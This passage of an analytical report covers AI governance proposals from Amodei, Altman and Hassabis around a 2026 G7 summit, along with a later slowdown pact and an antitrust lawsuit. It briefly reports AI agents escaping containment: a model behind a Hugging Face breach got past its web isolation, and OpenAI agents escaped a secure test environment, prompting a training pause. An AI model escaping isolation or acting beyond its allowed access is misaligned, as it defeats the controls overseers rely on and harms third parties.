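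The plan nevertheless won unusual praise. Altman called it "thoughtful", according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of regulation, thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. His approval may mean that the plan was practical, or that it required little of anyone at first.

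Fortune also relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the administration's own proposal for a self-regulatory body. Bessent had heard Hassabis at the Évian lunch, but he may already have known of Hassabis's plan, because Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration before publishing it. The lunch may therefore not have prompted the proposal.

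### The three designs compared

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared each man's plan to an existing institution. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. Hassabis had chosen FINRA as his model, and Altman had chosen the IAEA. The table combines their reported remarks at the lunch with what they wrote in June and July, because the accounts of the lunch omit many of the terms.

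| | Amodei's US-led coalition | Altman's international forum | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Democracies first, then other countries that meet the coalition's standards | Countries that follow the rules, starting with those at Évian | Developers of frontier models; member countries not stated |
| **Leader** | United States | United States, according to Lehane in June and Altman in July | United States |
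| **Role of the labs** | Submit to mandatory tests; part in writing them not stated | Undergo audits and certification; part in writing the standards not stated | Provide most of the money, advise on the first tests, submit models |
| **Power to enforce** | Governments can block a release; power over a member state not stated | None in the excerpts from Évian; loss of access in the July article | None at first, later exclusion from the US market; power abroad not stated |

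The designs differ most when a company refuses to cooperate. Suppose tests show that a new American model would substantially help someone make a pathogen, and its developer wants to release it anyway. Under Amodei's plan, the government could forbid the release immediately. Hassabis's body could only object until its tests became compulsory, after which it could keep the model off the American market. Altman's forum could presumably refuse to certify the company, but he did not say that the forum's members would then have to ban the model.

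None of the plans provides a way to punish the United States. Amodei's coalition would leave each country in charge of its own affairs, and the other two bodies would depend on American leadership. If Washington ignored a shared standard or cut off its allies again, as it did with the June directive, the allies could complain or leave.

Axios also reported a worry that the rules might entrench the companies that helped write them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification, while a start-up might not. Hassabis partly met this objection by exempting every model below the frontier. A start-up would face the full process only after it had built a model as powerful as its larger rivals', and by then it would probably have money too.

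Manthorpe saw a disagreement over the laboratories' role, with Hassabis wanting their support and Altman warning against giving them too much control. The disagreement was smaller than it sounded, because Altman told the leaders, according to Axios, that "no single lab should be making the decisions," which would still allow a body supported by several laboratories. On enforcement powers, Hassabis went further than Altman's company, OpenAI, which had asked in June that CAISI, the government's testing body, have no power to block a release. The body Hassabis proposed would eventually have that power. Altman's word "thoughtful" is too vague to show that he had changed his mind.

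### What Altman accepted

Accounts of Altman's position seem to contradict each other. Manthorpe wrote that Altman "rejected" Amodei's US-led coalition. On the same day, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the United States would lead Altman's proposed forum, which would be for "the different democratic countries".

Manthorpe's evidence for the rejection is Altman's remark about erring toward human liberty. In that remark, Altman objected to keeping the technology from people, and did not mention who should lead an international body or whether democracies should form one. The remark supports the word "rejected" fairly well if it refers to the plan to control access and isolate China, but it doesn't show that Altman rejected American leadership or a group of democracies.

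The evidence from Lehane is also incomplete, because Axios only paraphrased his statement about American leadership. The words it then quoted were about standards and access to models. Semafor, covering the same briefing, wrote more cautiously that the United States would "potentially" head the forum. The evidence from 17 June alone shows only that Altman's spokesman expected the United States to lead. Altman made his own position clear two weeks later by calling for a "US-led international forum", as SiliconANGLE reported.

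Lehane's phrase about democratic countries is harder to interpret. In May he had suggested that China might take part in a global body, according to Claims Journal. At Évian he may have narrowed the membership, or he may have been describing the people in the room. That description would be loose, since Altman had just sat beside el-Sisi, who led a military coup in Egypt in 2013. Macron also used the word loosely when he called the G7's guests "other democracies".

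Altman therefore seems to have accepted American leadership, a founding group of mostly democracies, and access that depends on following rules. All three were also part of Amodei's plan, so the Financial Times had grounds for reporting that Altman supported him. But no account shows Altman agreeing that the group should decide together whom to exclude, or that China's system of government should disqualify it. Both men asked for a "US-led" effort, but Amodei wanted it to contain China, while Altman wanted it to write tests.

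### Whether standards would work without a regulator

An OpenAI official told reporters that Carney had compared such a forum to the Financial Stability Board, but did not explain which features Carney had in mind. Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018.

The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen countries and territories. It has a small staff in Basel, Switzerland, and no power to fine a bank or overrule a government. Its members watch for dangers to the financial system and agree on recommendations, which each country puts into its own rules. The board reviews how well countries have done this and publishes the results, so a government that has fallen behind has to explain itself to the others. Every year it also names the banks whose failure would threaten the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital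 to absorb losses.

An AI forum could similarly publish a list of models that had crossed a dangerous threshold, and each government could then require the developers of those models to take extra precautions. This method suits the governments at Évian, all of which want common rules but will not give up their own authority.

It depends, however, on national regulators who can make companies obey. Banks had such regulators long before the board existed, but most countries have nothing comparable for frontier models. The European Union is an exception because its AI law already requires companies to evaluate and test their models and inform regulators, as POLITICO noted. Other governments would have to pass their own laws before the forum's recommendations had much effect.

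Carney's comparison also implies a wider membership than Lehane described. The G7 founded a smaller forerunner of the board in 1999. After the financial crisis, the G20 governments replaced it with the present board and brought in China, because a banking collapse there could hurt everyone. An engineered disease could too. Carney may not have intended this part of the comparison, but supporters of a global body could cite it as a precedent for starting with the G7 and expanding later.

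Two weeks after the lunch, Brookings argued for more enforcement than a board of this kind provides. It said that if companies can choose whether to comply, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Its best example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force cannot punish a country directly, but it can blacklist one, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with that country. An AI forum might do the same by listing countries that let dangerous models through, provided its members agreed to limit those countries' access to chips or models.

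The other example from Brookings is the Basel Committee, which sets capital requirements for banks. Central bankers from a larger group of countries than the G7 founded it in 1974, though Brookings credited G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 crisis. The main point still holds, since the committee's post-crisis rules worked largely through enforcement by national regulators.

Brookings also wanted standards for how AI companies behave in the market. Technical tests might show that a model is safe to release, but they would not stop its owner from shutting out rival software or refusing computing power to competitors. Brookings proposed that civil society groups help write these rules and that governments oversee the process. Google and Meta donate to Brookings, but here it argued against their commercial interests.

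Every addition would make agreement slower. Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British company Synthesia, thought standards would be "the most realistic to agree on". He is probably right about a shared test for hacking ability, but much less likely to be right about rules on competition, over which Europe and the United States have disagreed for years.

### Who would own the standards

Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral was suspicious of the idea. He told POLITICO that a company gains a foothold abroad and becomes unassailable there by "owning the standards and enforcing them". He said American firms tend to ask others to trust them to set standards at home and then export them.

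This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the French government agrees to buy AI only from suppliers certified by the forum. If American laboratories had advised on the tests, their models would probably pass on the first day, because their engineers would have designed them with similar tests in mind. Mistral might have to change its methods and reports to fit the tests, even if its model was just as safe. Foreign competitors would then have shaped the conditions for selling to Mistral's own government.

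Hassabis's exemption for less powerful models would not entirely solve this. He told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". A company below the threshold would avoid the cost of the test but lack the prestige, and a cautious hospital or bank might prefer a supplier that had passed.

Mensch has an obvious interest, because Mistral sells itself partly as a European alternative to the American companies. Europe also applies its own rules abroad, through an AI law that American laboratories must satisfy if they want European customers. His warning is therefore as much about who writes the standards as about the standards themselves. It would be much weaker if French and Japanese experts helped write the tests and could run them independently.

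Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, agreed that standards were urgent. "If AI leaders are worried about this, politicians are worried," he said, according to Manthorpe. He didn't choose between the designs. He also warned about losing the public's consent, a concern that applied to all of them and that neither companies nor experts could settle.

None of the three executives gave the public much of a role. Hassabis wrote that technologists alone could not decide what values people should live by, yet his board would consist of experts and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Altman's forum would include government representatives, technical experts and unspecified "others". A test can measure how often a model helps write a computer virus, but parents who dislike what a chatbot tells their children are unlikely to accept the chatbot because it passed that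 test. Brookings proposed including civil society, which would at least give those parents someone to complain to.

### Macron's platform and the G7 ministers

At his closing press conference, Macron promised the leaders would build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" over the following months. A number of democracies would use it to set common standards and share what they learned about security threats. He said ministers would meet in September to finalise the work, and that several leaders would join them.

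The plan included common standards and a place for nations to cooperate, two of the three functions Altman had given his forum. Macron's stated purpose, to prevent authoritarian regimes from obtaining frontier models, was closer to Amodei's. Macron did not say that the United States would lead.

Common standards for AI were already on the G7's agenda before the lunch. The G7 had drawn up a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, under Japan's presidency. Its digital ministers then promised, in a declaration issued in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026), to discuss making countries' methods of assessing AI risks easier to compare. That was 19 days before Altman asked the leaders for shared testing standards. The executives may still have made the work seem more urgent.

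None of the leaders' nine statements was devoted to frontier models, but the leaders did ask in writing for finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how such models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a commitment to "impartial evaluations and common standards" in methods for assessing AI models and "algorithmic systems". This closely resembles Altman's request, but officials normally negotiate such texts before a summit, and the mention of algorithmic systems suggests that the drafters may also have been thinking of social media.

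On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken that day with his G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation to tackle AI safety (Karadeglija 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). It is unclear whether this conversation was the meeting Macron had promised. The ministers held their formal discussion of AI security online on 20 October, with France in the chair and the United States taking part.

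That meeting ended in a chair's statement, which is usually weaker than a joint declaration because the presiding country uses it to summarise the discussion. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) is the fullest account and is based on the Japanese government's provisional translation. The ministers discussed how developers could find and reduce risks at every stage, including before putting a model on the market. They also wanted G7 members to take a common approach to understanding risks and sharing information about incidents.

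In the statement, the ministers preferred to draw on existing organisations rather than create a new forum or standards body. These included the OECD, an international network of AI testing institutes and the main standards organisations, with developers cooperating voluntarily. Digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs officials were already dealing with parts of the subject through four separate G7 channels. The ministers therefore considered setting up a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work, particularly if a serious problem with a frontier model developed quickly, but they left this as an option.

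If a new model began finding flaws in banking software, finance officials might hear of it from the banks while cybersecurity agencies heard from the developer. A high-level group could put the two reports together within hours. Without one, the officials and the agencies might each wait for the other to act.

The Japanese government described the October meeting as a follow-up to both the May meeting and the Évian summit. The ministers mainly took from the summit the aim of cooperating on standards and security. They did not adopt Altman's membership plan. He had suggested beginning with the countries at the lunch, but Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the October meeting only to discuss protecting children online and were absent from the discussion of frontier models.

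The G7's October statement includes unintended behaviour that could lead to people losing control of a model, a danger the ministers had not mentioned in May. No account of the lunch shows Amodei raising this danger, so there is no basis for attributing its addition to his speech.

The existing arrangements are also voluntary. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which grew out of Japan's presidency, developers report on how well they follow the G7's code of conduct. 春夏冬 found that 31 organisations had done so by October 2026, up from 19 in the first round in April 2025. But each company writes its own report, and a company that prefers to keep its methods secret can choose not to send one.

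On 9 November Carney's office published another text, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). It opens by reaffirming a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and "widely available to all". The last phrase matches what Altman had asked for at Évian, but Modi and Merz had asked for the same thing there.

### The White House accord

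The US government also began asking for common safety practices, but it started with the companies. On 29 September, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman rather than Altman.

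Under the accord, a company that develops frontier models should set up internal controls to track dangerous abilities, for example in biology, and to block cyberattacks. A dedicated team should manage those controls, and an outside auditor should check that they work. An independent committee of the company's board should read the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Company representatives would also meet regularly to agree on standards.

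The leading laboratories already had several of these practices, but these had not always been enough. Deutscher noted OpenAI's disclosure in August that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An outside auditor might find such a weakness earlier. But the company being audited appoints the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient unless the standards are clear and someone else reads the results.

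The accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described it as "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which matters after what happened to Anthropic in June. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model, but the accord does not give it that power. It also does not include other countries.

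Of the three designs, the accord is closest to Hassabis's, because it relies on the industry's expertise and begins with voluntary measures. But it lacks the central feature of his plan, a single body that would test every frontier model in the same way. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Altman had told the G7 leaders not to leave their responsibilities to laboratories like his. The accord leaves the companies to work out the standards, although a company can be responsible for its products while a government sets the limits.

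There is little evidence that the accord resulted from the talks at Évian. Axios reported at the time that Trump had signed an order on voluntary safety testing before the lunch. Between June and September, his administration also intervened against both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without a settled procedure. Hassabis told Axios that the improvised action against Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call". Any of these could explain the accord as well as the talks at Évian could.

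## How the press read the agreement, and whether it lasted

Reporters gave very different accounts of Amodei and Altman at Évian. The Financial Times and the outlets that followed it described two rivals coming together. Nusca, at Fortune, saw a common business interest, POLITICO saw the West uniting against China, and Manthorpe of Sky News saw shared alarm but sharp disagreement about the remedy. One Chinese report said Altman was in favour and Amodei in disgrace. In September the two men agreed again, this time in public and about slowing AI development. What they did then is better evidence for judging these accounts than the lunch at Évian.

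### Rivals, sellers or allies

Altman's support for Amodei was news because the two had got on badly. In March, Fortune (2026) wrote that they had refused to hold hands for a group photograph with Modi, and that Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". After Évian, Financial News wrote that Altman had backed Amodei's remarks and that Hassabis supported them both. Capacity described a "collective warning" from the people building the most capable systems.

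The best evidence for this reading is that all three men warned of similar dangers and asked governments to cooperate. But the Financial Times had also reported that Altman and Hassabis suggested a technical standards body and a US-led evaluation forum, neither of which was Amodei's coalition. National Technology News mentioned these proposals only in the last sentence of its summary, and Financial News omitted them.

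Nusca gave a less flattering explanation for the agreement. "There's little doubt that incentives are aligned," he wrote, noting that two of the three companies were moving toward stock market listings. Axios offers some support for this, reporting that heads of state repeatedly told Altman they wanted AI companies as dependable partners. A common interest in an open market explains why neither man wanted more orders like the June directive, but not why they asked for different institutions. They were also still competing for the same customers.

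POLITICO saw China as what united the participants. It had good evidence, because one participant's notes recorded several mentions of China, and Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia said afterwards that the G7 countries and their allies had to "band together" to win the AI race. Axios likewise wrote that all three leading executives wanted democracies to keep dominating AI. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) went furthest, calling the proposed coalition "a kind of NATO for AI". The comparison fits Amodei's plan reasonably well, because its members would defend each other, but it fits Altman's forum poorly, because the forum would write tests.

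Many reports from outside the United States focused more on American power than on whether Amodei and Altman agreed. On the morning of the lunch, Chan described growing European distrust of American technology companies. The European Commission had just announced measures to promote home-grown AI, and Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said the June directive had shown how countries could be left "in an extremely vulnerable position". In Taiwan, Li (2026) wrote in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that the companies wanted global rules while American strategic interests increasingly shaped those rules. Al Majalla described a West divided into ranks by access to American technology.

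Altman's speech supports this reading. He told the leaders that OpenAI appreciated the sovereignty of the democracies in the room, but that US law would govern the company. An ally worried about losing access therefore had the same problem with OpenAI as with Anthropic.

### What the seating meant

Axios took the seating plan as evidence that AI companies now ranked with states. Altman, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang also each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair normally used by a visiting president or prime minister. Ministers from around the world strained to see Altman as he came in.

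These courtesies show that governments wanted something from the companies, but they are weak evidence of equal power. A commerce department can take away a company's right to sell its main product by sending it a letter, but it cannot normally do that to another state. Axios acknowledged the conflict, calling the dispute between Anthropic and Trump a small test run of the battles to come.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) described the same photographs in *G7惊魂2.5小时！奥特曼笑坐，达里奥「受审」* (2026), a headline that translates roughly as "Two and a half hours of terror at the G7! Altman sits smiling, Dario 'on trial'". It wrote that Altman chatted happily at Trump's side while Amodei, "exiled" to the far side of the table, looked like a primary-school pupil after a scolding. It also suggested that Amodei was trying to win Trump's goodwill when he proposed a US-led coalition.

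The dramatic reading had some basis. Trump's government had shut off Anthropic's models, and POLITICO also noticed Trump apparently joking with Altman. But Amodei sat next to Macron, the host, which is usually a place of honour. Marc Benioff of Salesforce sat on Macron's other side, and 新智元 did not portray him as being on trial. Amodei's tense face in a photograph could have had many causes, including that his company's best products were offline.

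The suggestion about Trump's goodwill is more plausible, since Amodei seems to have stressed American leadership more at the lunch than in his June essay. But he had argued for a coalition of democracies since October 2024, when he had no such order to escape.

Any favour Altman had with the administration seems to have helped him little. Nine days later, he complained on X about the process it had used to restrict the release of GPT-5.6.

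### How one story changed in the retelling

CNBC's report of the lunch shows how easily Altman's separate proposal could be overlooked. Nicol-Schwarz's sources said that Amodei and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition. The Next Web kept the two proposals separate when it retold the story, naming only Anthropic and Google DeepMind in its headline and mentioning Altman's forum in its own sentence in the summary. It also said that the meeting had produced no binding commitments.

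A day later, PYMNTS put "Leading AI Execs" in its headline and added OpenAI to the companies calling for the coalition. It quoted Altman's description of his forum but also wrote that "the tech leaders" wanted the United States to lead and China to stay out. A reader would reasonably have concluded that Altman had asked for China's exclusion, but no first-hand account of the lunch reports that he did.

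The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic, Google DeepMind CEOs Call for US-Led AI Alliance at G7 Summit* named the right two companies in its headline, but told its Indian readers that Altman had "backed" their proposal. This seems to combine a Financial Times report that Altman supported Amodei's plea for unity with a CNBC report that Amodei proposed a coalition. Neither report claimed that Altman supported the coalition.

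新智元 also listed CNBC among its sources. It gave a vivid account of a quarrel among Americans, but described Amodei's proposal for the chip trade as "controls" without mentioning that he wanted to exclude China, the part that most affected its readers' own country. It turned CNBC's vague phrase about cooperating on "areas of intelligence" into a plan for spy agencies and AI companies to work closely together.

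### Sources and questions

Reporters who had mainly the plea for unity and the news of Altman's support tended to see agreement between the two men. Manthorpe, who had longer passages from the speeches, compared Amodei's wish to "isolate common adversaries" with Altman's preference for human liberty and saw a disagreement. Amodei's proposal was also easier for later writers to exaggerate, because it was known only in paraphrase, while OpenAI had released Altman's in his own words.

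Sourcing only partly explains why the outlets read the agreement differently. POLITICO had accounts from five attendees and detailed notes, probably the best material of any outlet, and still reported a spirit of collaboration. Axios quoted the same sentence about liberty that Manthorpe treated as a rejection of Amodei, but presented the three executives as broadly united.

The reporters were also asking different questions, so their accounts can both be right. POLITICO asked whether the West would hold together after Washington had cut off its allies, and by that measure a friendly lunch was a success. Manthorpe asked who would control the technology, which Amodei and Altman answered differently.

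By mid-July Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all published their proposals, so reporters no longer had to rely on accounts of a private lunch. Axios described the proposals as converging. All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, with the United States taking the lead, and none wanted a broad crackdown on less powerful AI. They still disagreed about whether a government should make the final decision. The proposals therefore support Manthorpe's account of the lunch fairly well, although the men agreed on more than his word "rejected" suggests.

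### Altman at the G20 meeting

In September, Altman spoke to the G20's innovation and technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the June directive, interviewed him. Altman called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists" and repeated his criticism of "doomerism". He did not name Amodei, but Anthropic was the obvious company for listeners to associate with that view.

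Altman's description of the danger had become much closer to Amodei's. Axios reported that he expected the next generation of models to be "sobering for everybody". He thought OpenAI's progress would from then on depend on how quickly it could make its systems safe. He said he was cautious because the models' abilities were growing rapidly, not because of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's agents had carried out during testing.

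Altman also told Axios that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, under a voluntary scheme, and that working more closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important. This was consistent with what he had proposed at Évian.

Altman seems to have spoken with some conviction. He was promoting American AI to foreign ministers, whom he had commercial reasons to reassure, and he chose to tell them about risks that his own company had failed to contain. But he was also about to release Astra, so his concern had not yet led OpenAI to give up a product. His remarks about doomerism suggest that the old rivalry was still strong.

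### The agreement to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Altman supported him the same day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." This endorsement was much more direct than anything on record from Évian. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, added, "Dario is right."

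In the most concrete part of the essay, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Evaluators with that access could follow safety work as it happened, instead of testing a finished model for a few days. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic had made its promise without waiting for anyone else, which is a sign of conviction. OpenAI's motives are harder to judge, because refusing after Anthropic's promise would have made it look as if it had something to hide.

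ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explained that Amodei's other proposals went much further. He wanted the leading laboratories, with help from democratic governments, to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also wanted those governments to negotiate with authoritarian ones. The easiest agreement to reach would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves would be the hardest.

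Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that a country slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage, and that the slowdown might make everyone much safer. Three months after asking the G7 to isolate China, he was describing bargains that China might sign. The two aims are compatible, since he had always hoped that a strong coalition could bargain with its adversaries, but the change of emphasis brought him closer to Altman's older idea of a worldwide agency.

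In his published replies, Altman supported the general aim, the inspectors and a federal framework of safety rules, but did not endorse the speed limit. He acted similarly at Évian, where he backed the appeal for unity and offered cyber defence tools but did not adopt the coalition.

A mutual slowdown would serve both companies' interests even if both men were sincere. Suppose OpenAI believes its next model needs six more months of safety work. If it waits alone, it may lose customers to Anthropic, and the world may still face an equally dangerous model. If both wait, neither loses ground to the other. In July, senior employees of several laboratories had described this problem in a joint statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Support for a joint pause is therefore weak evidence of conviction, because each company would lose much less by pausing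 together than by pausing alone.

The stock market plans provide a somewhat better test. In June Nusca had explained the rivals' agreement by pointing to their coming listings. By mid-September OpenAI had said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. A company interested only in reassuring investors would have had little reason to delay its listing, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for doing so. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for the slowdown, was still racing towards its own listing, according to ABC News.

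*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing the industry to accelerate. One was Trump, who rejected the calls for regulation and wanted American companies to stay ahead of China.

### The antitrust waiver

The companies also faced a legal obstacle to slowing down together. Antitrust law forbids competitors from making certain agreements that reduce competition, even with good intentions. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, subscribers might keep paying the same price for products that improved more slowly.

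Amodei therefore asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would not have to take part. Two days after the essay, Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lehane confirmed a day later that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman is therefore unlikely to have agreed with Amodei on a whim.

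The two men again wanted much the same result, but Amodei wanted the government's permission first, while Altman was willing to start without it. These positions fit their earlier views only loosely. Amodei had long wanted governments to have firmer powers over AI companies, but Altman had told the G7 leaders not to leave their responsibilities to laboratories like his.

Many people distrusted the request. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history cooperate under an exemption. In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". An exemption could be valuable to the companies, because when they discuss when a model will be safe to release, they are also discussing when a competitor's product will reach the market. But Amodei asked for it openly and limited it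 to safety, which would be unusual for someone trying to start a secret cartel.

Amodei had also faced an older charge of self-interest. In August David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That addresses the fear that rules would stop progress, but not the suspicion that large companies would cope with them better than small ones.

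Even a waiver from Washington would have solved only part of the problem. Constantin pointed out that the European Union had stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004. Its one informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors was for sustainability. Companies operating in Europe would have had to judge for themselves whether a slowdown was legal there.

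### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hoped to represent everyone in the United States who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) summarised the alleged harm as a loss in the value of their subscriptions. The subscribers wanted three times their losses in damages and an order stopping the coordination.

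The subscribers relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies do not break it by making the same decision independently, so the subscribers had to show that the four companies had agreed. They had no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Their complaint alleged that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The subscribers treated Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof that they intended to coordinate.

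This argument takes the story of united rivals as literally as possible, and it shares a weakness with some of the reporting from Évian. Altman agreed that companies should control the pace of frontier AI development and let inspectors in, but neither statement set a date or a maximum rate of progress. Lehane's confirmation that the companies had been working together could be more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies were working on.

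The plaintiffs did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. By that standard, they probably would not have objected to Altman supporting Amodei in front of the G7 leaders. The lawsuit is therefore evidence that a shared interest can create legal trouble, but it offers little evidence of whether the two men believed what they said.

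OpenAI soon provided better evidence by slowing down on its own. On 26 September Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI had a practical reason to pause, since it needed to find out how the agents had escaped, but it paused without a waiver and without waiting for Anthropic to do the same.
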